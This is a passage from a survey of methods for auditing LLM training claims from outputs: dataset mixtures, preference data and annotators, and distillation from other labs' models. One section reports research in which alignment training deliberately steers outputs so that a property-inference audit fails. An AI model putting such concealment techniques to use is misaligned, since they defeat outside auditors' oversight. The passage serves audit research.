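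Sampling works when a model has learned to generate the whole text, as it does in pretraining. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) prompted each of two small models with known pretraining mixtures 2,048 times with a single random token, then used a classifier to sort the outputs by source. The estimated shares were close to the true ones for most sources. The main error was classifying some Common Crawl text as C4, which is itself a subset of Common Crawl.

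This fails on chat models, which respond to a stray token with something like "Hello, how can I help you?", so Mansour and Heckel had to send them questions from an instruction dataset instead. That worked for comparing the models' styles, but it can't show how common each topic or language was in the training data, because the topics and languages of the answers depend on the auditor's questions. An auditor who writes a fifth of the questions in French will get about a fifth of the answers in French, whatever the developer trained on.

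Some formulas are meant to improve on the raw count. *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models* (2024) equates a domain's share of the outputs with *e* raised to minus the model's average loss on that domain, then uses a fitted law to estimate pretraining shares from the losses. The first step is doubtful because a domain of very varied text can have a high loss and still make up much of the model's output.

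*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, instead of sampling. It estimates that 63% of the data used to build GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code. But developers normally fix the tokenizer before pretraining, so it contains no trace of later fine-tuning.

### When alignment training moves the share

Released chat models usually go through preference training or reinforcement learning after SFT, and either can change what a model includes in its output without being asked. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (June 2026), the ChatDoctor team of Huang, Yadav and colleagues showed that a developer can deliberately make this effect large. They took Llama-1 models fine-tuned on data with 30%, 50% or 70% women and trained each one further until about half the fictional patients it generated were women.

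To do this with DPO, they sampled outputs and labelled each patient's gender. If fewer than 50% of the patients were women, they marked outputs with women as preferred and outputs with men as rejected. If more than 50% were women, they did the reverse. With GRPO, they rewarded outputs with whichever gender was under-represented in the current batch and stopped once the share of women was within three percentage points of the target.

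For models trained on whole dialogues, the sampling method's error rose from 3.5 points to 17.4 after DPO and 13.6 after GRPO. Both are worse than the 13.0 the paper reports for a constant guess. The models' medical answers were about as good as before by the paper's measure, so an ordinary quality check would not reveal the change.

This happens because sampling assumes that the model's outputs still follow the fine-tuning data, and the extra training changes the outputs without changing that data. Word frequencies also shift, since a model that writes about fewer men uses "his" less often, but they don't all shift together, so the reference-model method was more resistant. Its error rose from 3.3 points to 6.9 after DPO and 8.2 after GRPO, still better than guessing. Unfamiliar prompts also helped the auditor. With four openings that the extra training had not used, sampling's error was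 11.7 points after DPO and 7.6 after GRPO, compared with 4.2 for the models without this training.

DPO may also have overshot, so that models trained on mostly male patients now invented slightly more women than men, and vice versa. That would explain an error larger than that of a constant guess. On the unfamiliar prompts, "his" did become more common in models whose original data had more women. An auditor who knew about the DPO step could apply it to reference models and perhaps exploit the reversal. But if DPO brought every model to exactly 50%, the calibration line for the count would be flat.

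This experiment tested deliberate steering. Ordinary alignment training doesn't aim for a chosen share of women, and the study didn't measure how such training affects that share. It may leave some shares unchanged and shift others a great deal, for instance if annotators dislike a certain tone or topic. The auditor of a released chat model doesn't know which has happened. The model has also probably learned from answers only, and in that case counting did worse than guessing even before anyone tried to hide anything.

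A bare count from a closed chat model is weak evidence about its fine-tuning data, however many outputs the auditor labels. The auditor has a much better chance with a small company's fine-tune of a known open model, especially if the property shows up in the answers and the claim is far from the truth. With matched reference models, an auditor could reasonably hope to tell 20% from 70%, but the accuracy reported for answers-only training is too low to tell 19.9% from 25%.

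### Can any of this reach preference data?

Huang and colleagues estimated shares only in supervised fine-tuning data. Their DPO experiment suggests why preference data would be harder. Each pair contained one text about a female patient and one about a male patient, so half the texts in the preference dataset were about female patients whichever side the labels favoured. The model's outputs shifted according to the labels, so an auditor who counted the outputs would learn something about the labels but nothing about the mixture of texts. None of this work gives a way to check a claim such as "19.9% of the pairs are multilingual" from a finished model.

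The criteria behind the labels are easier to study, at least for someone who has the dataset. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven preference datasets in *What's in My Human Feedback?* Their method finds recurring differences between paired answers, uses a language model to describe each difference, and estimates how much each one changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. In data from LMArena, where users vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered that chance by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19.

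In predicting the labels, these descriptions improved on chance by about two-thirds as much as a trained reward model did. In one dataset, they also matched 60% of annotators' written explanations for their choices, compared with 33% for randomly chosen descriptions. But the method can detect a preference only if the paired answers differ in the relevant way. If both answers to every question are equally formal, for example, the labels contain no information about formality.

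*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) instead has a language model compress the labels into a short list of written principles. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) give reasons not to treat such a list as the rules the annotators followed. Across three datasets, a language model following the recovered principles predicted 64.5% of unseen labels correctly, where chance is 50%. A simple majority vote among the same principles got 60.7% and agreed with the language model's choices only 73% of the time. The list doesn't specify what to do when, say, correctness and brevity conflict, so whoever applies it has to decide. Clifford and colleagues also found that quite different lists could predict the labels equally well.

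An auditor with access to the reward model but not the dataset could write pairs of answers, treat the reward model's scores as labels, and apply either method. The result would show which kinds of answers the reward model scores higher in the auditor's pairs, but not which pairs the developer collected or how often the annotators disagreed.

Other researchers try to recover the reward from the trained model's behaviour. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two very small Pythia models to avoid toxic language, then fitted a reward to the difference between their outputs before and after training. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or not with 84% and 89% accuracy. However, the researchers had paired toxic outputs from before training with non-toxic ones from after, so they already knew which criterion they were looking for.

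*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an auditor's position, with a method that needed only sampled text. It trains a scoring model to pick out an aligned model's answer from a set that also contains several answers from the same model before alignment. The relation behind DPO implies that a scorer that separates the two models' answers well has learned the reward divided by β, up to a constant for each prompt. In the experiments, the recovered scores had a correlation of about 0.89 or more with the true reward.

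That text has to come from both models, and even a correct reconstruction is not unique. Doubling every reward and doubling β produces the same final model, so we can't tell from behaviour alone whether it was trained on strong preferences with a high β or mild preferences with a low β. Joselowitz and colleagues found a version of this problem in practice, where eight recovered rewards classified toxicity about equally well but scored the same sentences differently.

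An auditor who has only the final model's text can't make the comparison that Beigi and colleagues rely on. A model that often uses bulleted lists may have learned to do so from SFT answers, from annotators who preferred them, or from a reward model that scored formatting as if it were quality, and its replies look the same in each case. The auditor can therefore describe the model's tendencies in detail but can't tell which of them came from the preference data. The text also doesn't show the rejected answers, the ties, the disagreements between annotators, or the questions on which both answers were alike.

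## Inferring who the annotators were

Some claims concern the people who labelled the preference data, such as NVIDIA's claim of more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators' preferences influence the model, so people have tried to infer from its habits who the annotators might have been. The best-known attempt concerns the word "delve".

### The case of "delve"

In April 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* that ChatGPT's vocabulary might come from African annotators. Willison (2024) summarised the reasoning on his blog. AI companies often outsource annotation to countries such as Nigeria, where wages are low and many people have excellent English. Formal Nigerian English has a slightly different vocabulary, so annotators there may have preferred answers with words such as "delve", and the model would then have learned to use them more.

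In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) tested parts of this conjecture. They identified 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 overused and that had spread through medical abstracts without an obvious cause. "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words between 2020 and 2024. They then searched a collection of texts from different national varieties of English and found no variety in which the 21 words were especially common. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because most varieties had about a million words of text. Even if Nigerians used "delves" five times as often as the scientists of 2020, we would expect to find it about once in a million words.

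Juzek and Ward also compared Meta's Llama 2 before and after post-training, using per-word entropy to measure how improbable a text is under each model. Post-training lowered the entropy from 1.62 to 1.05 for abstracts written by people, and from 1.63 to 0.89 for abstracts written by ChatGPT. The larger drop for ChatGPT's abstracts fits the idea that human feedback favours this style. But Llama's post-training also included supervised fine-tuning, and the measure covers the whole text, not just the 21 words.

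For a more direct test, they asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without them, though the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.174). When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants chose the other abstract about 58% of the time, perhaps because they had come to associate the word with AI. The experiment was also flawed because ChatGPT had to work the words into abstracts where they sometimes didn't fit, which probably made those abstracts worse.

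*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) was a better-designed follow-up. The researchers had versions of Llama 3.2 from before and after post-training complete the same 9,853 abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words, and the verb "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The researchers then had the post-trained model write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts and selected 30 pairs of similar length, with many of the words the model favoured in one version and few in the other. They recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, and kept 4,039 ratings after excluding careless participants. Participants preferred the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time (*p* < 0.01).

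That *p*-value treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4%, but with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split (*p* ≈ 0.13). They report this estimate as highly significant, but their test compares it with zero instead of 50%.

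Even a clear preference wouldn't have confirmed Hern's conjecture, because the study had no comparison group from, say, Britain or the United States, where annotators might like the same words. Juzek and Ward say that age, location, dialect or the task could be responsible. Most of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so young annotators anywhere might favour them. People who skim unfamiliar text for money, wherever they live, might also treat impressive words as a sign of quality.

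*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) also attributes chatbots' frequent use of the "not X but Y" construction to human feedback. It acknowledges that this is an inference, since its measurements don't compare models before and after alignment.

### Matching a model's opinions to survey groups

Another approach is to give a model survey questions and see whose answers it matches. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) did this with seven open reward models. For each question, the researcher scored every possible answer with the reward model and converted the scores into percentages, so that higher-scoring answers got larger shares. The match with a demographic group is

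$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{d\big(D_{\text{model}}(q),\, D_{\text{group}}(q)\big)}{d_{\max}}\right)$$

where *Q* is the set of questions, *D* the distribution of answers, *d* a distance between two distributions and *d*_max its largest possible value. A match of 1 means that the distributions are identical.

On PRISM, a dataset of human feedback with information about each participant, the reward models' match with all participants together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. Part of this range may come from the scale of the models' scores. The conversion turns a one-point difference between two answers into 73% and 27%, and a two-point difference into 88% and 12%. A model that scores the answers two points apart would therefore match an evenly divided group less well than one that scores them one point apart, even though both prefer the same answer.

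The order in which the models matched different groups was more stable. On American opinion surveys, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical order. It was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.30 for ethnic groups and 0.05 for citizenship. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. The developers probably didn't all hire their annotators there, and one of the seven models, Starling, learned from GPT-4's rankings. An auditor can't learn much about one model's annotators from a resemblance that appears in nearly every model.

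*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) studied chat models instead. The researchers asked four Llama and Qwen models to rate offensive or violent posts. They profiled each model's uncertainty in the cases where its rating differed from every human rating, then looked for the annotators with the most similar profiles. The annotators all came from one dataset, which was well balanced by region, age and gender.

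When the researchers built the models' profiles from that same dataset, each model had a different closest group:

| Model | Closest group | Share of that group among the closest quarter of annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Women aged 30–50, Oceania | 35.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Men aged 30–50, Indian cultural sphere | 34.2% |
| Qwen-7B | Women aged 18–30, Indian cultural sphere | 31.8% |
| Qwen-1.5B | Men aged 18–30, Arab cultural sphere | 29.2% |

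Young men from sub-Saharan Africa were the second-closest group to the larger Llama model and the most distant from the smaller one. But when the profiles came from any of three other datasets, all four models were closest to the women from Oceania and furthest from the young African men. Lai and colleagues suspect that the models share a bias from pretraining, but the evidence is thin. About 21.5% of the 169 African men were in the closest quarter, compared with the 25% expected by chance, and the standard error is about 3.3 points. The figures were also nearly identical for every model and dataset, so they may depend more on the method than on the models.

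The choice of dataset matters for larger models too. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with about 220,000 human ratings from five datasets of offensive language. Both models agreed more with women in four datasets and more with men in the fifth. When the researchers averaged each group's ratings, the only difference that held in all five datasets was that the models agreed more with white annotators than with Black annotators.

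Even so, demographics explained very little. A statistical model using gender, ethnicity and the dataset had a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means the predictors don't help at all. This rose to 0.213 when the team added the rating itself, how hard the post was to judge, how readily the annotator took offence, and how far the annotator agreed with their own group. An auditor who finds that a model "rates like a woman" may only have found that the women in that dataset got easier posts.

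### Same annotators, different values

A reward model starts as a language model and keeps some of that model's preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "Love". Another, built by the same developer with the same preference data but on Llama, favoured forms of "Freedom".

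Christian and colleagues found that the contrast between these answers was already present in the base models, before any preference training. It appeared in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama gave to words about relationships and words about individual achievement. An auditor who saw only the answers might have attributed the contrast to two quite different groups of annotators.

They then trained their own reward models on both, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Training on roughly 100,000 pairs mostly removed it, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two. In another developer's reward models, a large gap between Gemma and Llama remained after more than 630,000 pairs, though that developer used a training method that may help preserve the base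 model's preferences.

An auditor could allow for this by training reference models from the same base on labels from known groups of annotators, similar to how one calibrates an estimate of a dataset's composition. None of the opinion-matching studies above did this, so they show whose opinions a model's answers resemble, but not how that resemblance would change with different annotators.

### Why the average hides the pool

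Suppose an auditor could remove the base model's influence entirely. The preference labels themselves might still not reveal who gave them. Reward models usually learn from such labels through the Bradley–Terry model, which relates the probability *P* that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B to the difference between the answers' rewards:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}, \qquad r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

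If half the annotators choose A 80% of the time and the other half choose it 40% of the time, they choose A 60% of the time overall, and the fitted reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if every annotator chose A 60% of the time. The labels don't record whether the annotators were divided, so a model trained on them can't show it.

The fitted gap isn't the average of the two groups' gaps, which would be 1.39 and −0.41 if fitted separately and average 0.49. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that anonymous preferences are not, in general, enough to recover annotators' average reward. DPO instead ranks answers by how often they would beat the alternatives, a rule known as the Borda count.

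Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices between two answers reveal only the average preference. The same average can hide lasting disagreement between annotators, or annotators who had no preference but had to choose. The next table adds a group of that kind to the example, and gives the results of two further checks on the annotators:

| Annotators | Share choosing A | Same person gives the same answer twice | Would choose "no preference" if allowed |
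|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 60% | 52% | 0% |
| Half choose A 80% of the time, half 40% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| 20% always choose A, the rest toss a coin | 60% | 60% | 80% |

Asking the same person twice separates the uniform group from the other two, provided they don't remember their first answer. Only a "no preference" option separates the divided group from the coin-tossers. Both checks require access to the annotators or to detailed records of their work, and neither would show whether the two halves of a divided group differed by nationality, age or how they had read the instructions.

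Comparisons among many answers are a partial exception. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reports that two groups of annotators that each follow the Bradley–Terry model can almost always be separated if there are at least five answers and every possible pair is labeled. Five answers form ten pairs, and the ten average preferences are enough to estimate nine unknowns: four reward gaps for each group, and the groups' relative size. But an ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, so an outsider who queries it gets only four gaps for the five answers, which is not enough information to separate the groups.

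### Other explanations for the same preferences

If a model favours short answers, its annotators may have liked them, or the developer may have told the annotators to prefer them. Lodoen and Orchard note that instructions can bias feedback systematically. Two very different groups could produce similar labels by following the same detailed guide.

Developers also choose which annotators and labels to keep. Lodoen and Orchard describe how OpenAI selected GPT-3 annotators who often agreed with one another, while Anthropic selected people who wrote well. Such selection can make annotators from many countries look more alike than the populations they come from. NVIDIA averages the three ratings that agree best, which has a similar effect because it discards the most unusual opinions. A developer could therefore accurately report the nationalities of everyone it hired, even if some of them had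 little influence on the model.

Some labels don't come from people. Developers can have another model compare the answers, as Starling's did, and annotators may use a chatbot without telling anyone. Alipour and colleagues cite evidence that professional annotators already use language models to work faster. If annotators in Nairobi and Manila paste the same questions into the same chatbot, their labels will reflect the chatbot's preferences more than those of people in either city.

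### Which annotator claims outputs can test

Outputs are most useful when a claim implies a specific ability. Suppose a developer says native Finnish speakers rated its model's Finnish answers, and the reward model is public. An auditor could write pairs of answers that differ only in a grammatical mistake that native speakers would nearly always notice. If the reward model scored the incorrect answer higher half the time, that would cast doubt on the claim, or at least suggest that these ratings had little effect. The evidence would be stronger if a reference model, trained from the same base on ratings by known native speakers, did much better. A high score on the test would prove little, because the base model may have learned Finnish grammar in pretraining.

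The same approach could use mistakes that doctors reliably catch to test a claim that doctors rated medical answers. With a closed model, the auditor would have to ask the finished assistant to compare the answers, and its choices would also reflect the rest of its training.

An auditor can use survey matching to test a different kind of claim, that a model reflects the opinions of a certain population. This claim is about the model's behaviour, so testing it doesn't require knowing who the annotators were. A poor match on a well-chosen set of questions would count against the claim, but it would not show that the developer had hired annotators from outside that population.

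A claim about the number of annotators, such as NVIDIA's, is almost impossible for an outsider to check from outputs, because a few dozen people with the same average preferences could have produced an equivalent model. Outsiders can't infer annotators' pay, location or working conditions from outputs either. An annotator who moves from Lagos to London or gets a pay rise may keep giving the same ratings. To check such claims, an auditor needs contracts, payroll records and work logs, and preferably interviews with the annotators.

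## Testing whether a model was trained on another model's answers

Microsoft AI's claim "We don't distill from other labs" means that it doesn't train its models on answers from other labs' models. An outsider who doubts this rarely has the training answers, but can get new ones by questioning the suspected teacher, the model whose answers may have been used. Distillation attribution compares the suspected student's answers with those of several possible teachers, so it doesn't require the training data. The results are hard to interpret because two models can write alike even if neither learned from the other.

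If the teacher's owner planted no marks in its answers, an audit goes roughly as follows:

1. List candidate teachers: models whose answers the developer could have obtained before it trained the suspect, plus a few that it almost certainly didn't use.
2. Put the same prompts, typically a few hundred, to the suspect and to every candidate.
3. Measure how close the suspect's answers are to each candidate's.
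4. Estimate how close a model with a different teacher, or none, would come to each candidate.
5. Name a candidate if the suspect is clearly closer to it than that, and otherwise abstain.

### Comparing habits of grammar

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes SCOUT, a method that follows these steps using text alone. It takes the first 2,000 characters of each answer, replaces every word with a tag for its part of speech, and counts all runs of three, four or five tags. For example, "Let me try" becomes verb, pronoun, verb. This removes most of the content but keeps the phrasing, which differs considerably between models. Qwen-3-8B often writes "let me", Llama 3.3 often uses headings such as "Step 1: Define", and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, drops subjects and articles ("Need third").

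SCOUT builds each candidate's profile by averaging its counts over 200 prompts. Patterns that all candidates use about equally often don't help tell them apart, so SCOUT discards the 15% of patterns whose frequency varies least across candidates, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

For prompt *i*, let δᵢ(*S*, *k*) be the distance between the suspect's answer and candidate *k*'s profile, measured as 1 minus the cosine between the two lists of counts. These raw distances can mislead because some candidates write in a generic style that is close to everyone's. SCOUT therefore also measures how far the other candidates are from candidate *k*. If μᵢ(*k*) is their average distance on prompt *i*, and σ(*k*) the standard deviation of all their distances, the suspect's score is

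$$Z(S,k) = \frac{1}{\sigma(k)} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\delta_i(S,k) - \mu_i(k)\right]$$

Suppose the suspect is closer to candidate A, at an average distance of 0.40, than to candidate B, at 0.45. The other candidates have an average distance of 0.42 from A and 0.60 from B, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases. The suspect therefore scores −0.4 for A and −3 for B. It is about as close to A as the other candidates are, but much closer to B than they are.

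SCOUT picks the candidate with the lowest score. If abstaining is allowed, it picks that candidate only when the gap to the next-lowest score, 2.6 in this example, reaches a threshold the auditor set using students with known teachers.

The signal seems to come from the teacher. Jang and colleagues trained the same base models on answers from three teachers, all sampled at the same settings. Each of the 19 resulting students moved closest to its own teacher. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) reports a similar result for a different method, ATLAS, which traced two students to GPT although one was built on Qwen and the other on Llama.

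### Twelve descendants of DeepSeek-R1

A released model has often been trained further after distillation, which could hide the teacher's style. Jang and colleagues tested this using DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose developer also released smaller models trained on R1's answers. Other groups had trained two of these smaller models further and published twelve resulting models. Ten of the twelve were trained with reinforcement learning or self-play, without new answers from R1, and the other two were trained on more of R1's answers.

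The team compared SCOUT with two earlier methods. One is PoS Templates, which Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues introduced in *Who Taught You That?* (2025). Like SCOUT, it uses parts of speech, but it trains a classifier on individual answers instead of building a profile. In its original five-way test, its accuracy was well above the 20% expected by chance but left "considerable room for improvement".

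The other is DistillDetect, from *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It scores each candidate's answers by subtracting the suspect's loss on them from the loss of an earlier checkpoint of the same model. Membership tests use the same subtraction to correct for difficulty, but DistillDetect applies it to answers that the suspect may never have seen. It requires token probabilities from both the suspect and the earlier checkpoint.

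The table shows how many of the twelve descendants each method traced to R1 when choosing from ten candidates. Each prompt set had 200 prompts. The last row is for a commercial language model that the team asked to pick the candidate with the most similar style.

| Method | Needs beyond text | Mathematics: OpenMathInstruct | Mathematics: s1 | Conversation: OASST1 | Conversation: Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
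| SCOUT | Nothing | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| PoS Templates | Nothing | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| DistillDetect, checkpoint from before distillation | Token probabilities, checkpoint | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| DistillDetect, checkpoint from after distillation | Token probabilities, checkpoint | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Solar Pro 4 as judge | Nothing | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

DistillDetect did badly with the later checkpoint because that checkpoint had already been distilled from R1. Comparing a descendant with it shows the effect of the reinforcement learning but not of the distillation, which both models share. An outside auditor could easily choose the wrong checkpoint, since developers don't always say which of their checkpoints came before a distillation.

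The mathematics results are less impressive than they look, because even a general-purpose chatbot could recognise R1's style. R1 writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers a mathematics problem, so the 2,000 characters that SCOUT reads are nearly all reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues hid R1's reasoning and compared only its final answers, DistillDetect's accuracy on the models distilled from R1 fell from 100% to zero. The leading closed models hide their exact reasoning, so an auditor can't assume the results for R1 apply to them. SCOUT did recognise models distilled from Llama 3.3, which doesn't produce long reasoning, so it doesn't always depend on it.

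SCOUT clearly did best on conversation, but this depended on calibration. Without it, the method traced just two of the twelve descendants to R1 on OASST1 and one on Dolly. The result also depends heavily on how many patterns the filter removes. On OASST1, SCOUT traced all twelve descendants to R1 when the filter removed 10% or 15% of patterns, five when it removed 5%, and only one when it removed none or 25%. Jang and colleagues used 15% throughout and describe the range from 10% to 15% as stable. That range is narrow, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model can't tell from the verdict whether the same setting still works. The twelve descendants also came from only two parents and one teacher, so they amount to far fewer than twelve independent successes.

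With only five prompts, SCOUT correctly traced an average of 10.7 of the twelve descendants on OpenMathInstruct and 11.7 on Dolly.

### When the true teacher is missing

The test on the descendants didn't let SCOUT abstain, so it always had to name one of the ten candidates. Jang and colleagues also count it as a success that SCOUT didn't choose R1 for the two base models from before the distillation. But SCOUT must have named another candidate for each of them, and an auditor who believed those answers might have made two false accusations.

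The team tested whether SCOUT abstains when the true teacher is not among the candidates. It used 38 small students it had trained, half on mathematics and half on conversation, with about 1,000 answers each. When the pool of four candidates included the true teacher, SCOUT found it for 18 of the 19 mathematics students and 15 of the 19 conversation students. When the team removed the true teacher, SCOUT named no candidate for any of the 38. With no errors among the 19 students in each group, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 15%, and the students shared four base models and three teachers. The result again depended heavily on the filter setting. With 25% of patterns removed instead of 15%, SCOUT would have named a wrong candidate for at least 13 of the 19 mathematics students.

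The threshold is another weakness, because the strength of the signal depends on the teacher. Rawat and colleagues set DistillDetect's threshold without using one teacher's students, then tested it on those students. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 83% when they left out only students built on one base model, and the method made false detections for 5 of 19 students instead of none. SCOUT made no false detections in the same kind of test, partly because it requires the same result on two prompt sets. However, its correct decisions on single mathematics prompt sets fell from 74 of 76 to 58 of 76. Real audits often face this problem, because nobody has a collection of known students for the teacher in question.

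Nobody has yet tested SCOUT's abstention rule on released models that went through further training, which is the situation an auditor would usually face.

### What the outputs no longer show

Even a correct match may not identify the exact teacher. Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on seven models trained on R1's answers, and it traced all seven to R1 when choosing among the usual ten candidates. When they added the other six students to the candidates for each model, SCOUT picked R1 for only one of the seven. R1's students write so much like R1 that text alone couldn't separate them, so a cautious conclusion from text alone would be limited to a family of models. DistillDetect still got six of the seven right when given the correct earlier checkpoint.

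Choosing the candidate pool is also partly guesswork. Jang and colleagues say outsiders don't yet have a principled way to do it. Older models can also become unavailable. For the conversation tests, Jang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4 because the service they used no longer offered the older model.

Further training on a second teacher's answers quickly hides the first teacher. The team trained students on one teacher's answers and then on 800 answers from another. SCOUT identified the second teacher in 16 of 36 cases after 40 of those answers, and in all 36 after 200. For a separate set of 18 students, the team removed the second teacher from the candidate pool to see whether SCOUT would then pick the first. SCOUT ranked the first teacher top in all 18 cases near the start of the second round of training but in only 6 at the end, the number expected from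 guessing among three candidates.

Preference training and reinforcement learning did much less damage. Across thirteen published series of checkpoints, including OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, every model was closer to its known teacher, relative to the other candidates, after distillation than before.

There is also a general limit on recovering a model's history from its outputs. Suppose an auditor has to decide between two equally likely training histories. With TV as the total variation distance between the two distributions of everything the auditor might observe (0 if they are identical, 1 if they never overlap), the accuracy can't exceed

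$$\frac{1 + \text{TV}}{2}$$

If TV is 0.2, no method can be right more than 60% of the time. Using more prompts can increase TV, but not if both training histories lead to models that behave identically. So when SCOUT abstains, the developer may still have used one of the candidates at an earlier stage.

### Training guilty and innocent models

SCOUT uses the other candidates to estimate how a model behaves if it wasn't trained on the teacher's answers. A more direct approach is to train models with and without those answers. Chen and Du (2026) did this in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, with a teacher from the Qwen2.5 family and suspects built on Llama 3.2. They fine-tuned 50 shadow models on the teacher's reasoning and another 50 on the dataset's reference answers, using a random half of 500 questions for each model.

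For each question, they measured how well every model predicted the teacher's reasoning, then computed LiRA's likelihood ratio with distilled and independent models as the two groups. They added the logarithms of these ratios over all questions to get a total, Λ. To get a p-value, they ranked the suspect's total among those of the independent shadow models, as in the example with 99 comparison models.

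Single questions barely separated the two groups, with an AUC of 0.67, but the totals separated them completely. The test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent one. With 50 independent shadow models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, so a lower one would require training more shadow models.

Chen and Du also trained suspects on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning. Λ fell when the teacher had written the paraphrases and fell further when a Mistral model had written them. The test still flagged all these suspects at the 5% level, although their totals lay between the two groups. Shadow models trained on paraphrased text restored a clear separation, but a real auditor would have to guess that the developer had paraphrased the data.

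The false positive rate was measured only on independent models that had learned from reference answers. An innocent developer might instead have used reasoning written by its own model, or by another teacher with permission. Its model would fit neither group and might predict the suspected teacher's reasoning better than any of the 50 independent models. An auditor should therefore add shadow models trained on other teachers' reasoning.

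The test also assumes that the suspect's training data included the 500 questions, which the teacher's owner might know from its query logs, and that the developer trained the suspect in the same way as the shadow models. Training 100 models would cost far more at the scale of a leading commercial model.

### Habits in the use of tools

Models that act as agents also leave traces in the sequence of tools they call. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on simulated customer-service tasks in which the model looks up accounts and changes orders. Any model that cancels a flight has to call the cancellation tool, so agreement on that call is uninformative. The paper therefore treated a tool as mandatory if every successful model used it on a task, and measured agreement only on the remaining, optional tools. It also compared habits such as checking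 a record after changing it, and how models reused one tool's output in later calls.

The reference model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its reasoning mode. The reasoning version of Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made the same optional choices as the reference 82.6% of the time, compared with 81.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Averaged over the three tool measures, Kimi-K2 scored 82.7%, Opus 4.1 83.0% and GPT-5 76.1%. Like Claude, Kimi-K2 also tended to use replies such as "Excellent!" and "Perfect!".

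The measure detected distillation in at least one case. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on 200 of Claude's task records, which raised its tool score with Claude from 0.59 to 0.72 and lowered its score with DeepSeek-R1 from 0.64 to 0.59. In a simpler comparison of the tool sequences, the model had moved closer to both Claude and DeepSeek-R1.

It is much harder to say how unusual Kimi-K2's score is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning agreed with its own reasoning mode on 79.1% of optional choices, less than both Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.6, a model from another Chinese company. Kimi-K2 without reasoning managed only 70.2%, slightly below GPT-5. On tasks that both models in a pair completed, Kimi-K2's agreement on optional tools was 0.66 with Claude and 0.14 with GPT-5. On tasks that both failed, it was 0.36 with Claude and 0.39 with GPT-5. The overall resemblance is real, but with so much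 variation between modes of the same model it is weak evidence of distillation. Moonshot may also have trained Kimi-K2 in simulated environments that reward the same cautious habits. (The accusation about a later model, Kimi K3, is a separate matter.)

### How models come to resemble one another innocently

A developer can train a model on a competitor's answers without querying the competitor's model, because public datasets contain many model-written answers. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data, for example, includes responses from GPT-4o, and OLMo 3's includes responses from DeepSeek-R1. A model trained on these datasets will pick up some of the style of the models that wrote the answers. A test could therefore correctly identify GPT-4o as the source of the answers without showing that the developer collected them from OpenAI's service or broke its terms.

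Chatbot answers have also spread across the web, so a model can pick up a competitor's phrasing during pretraining. If the developer has released its base model, the auditor can run the same comparison on it. If the base model already shows the resemblance, distillation isn't needed to explain it. For a closed model, the auditor can at least compare other models from the same period, since widespread web text should have affected them too.

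Shared suppliers are harder to rule out. Two developers may buy answers from the same company, and its writers may follow one style guide or paste the questions into the same chatbot. Both models would then produce answers with the same patterns, even though neither developer had trained on the other's outputs. Only someone with the contracts and delivery records can tell whether this happened.

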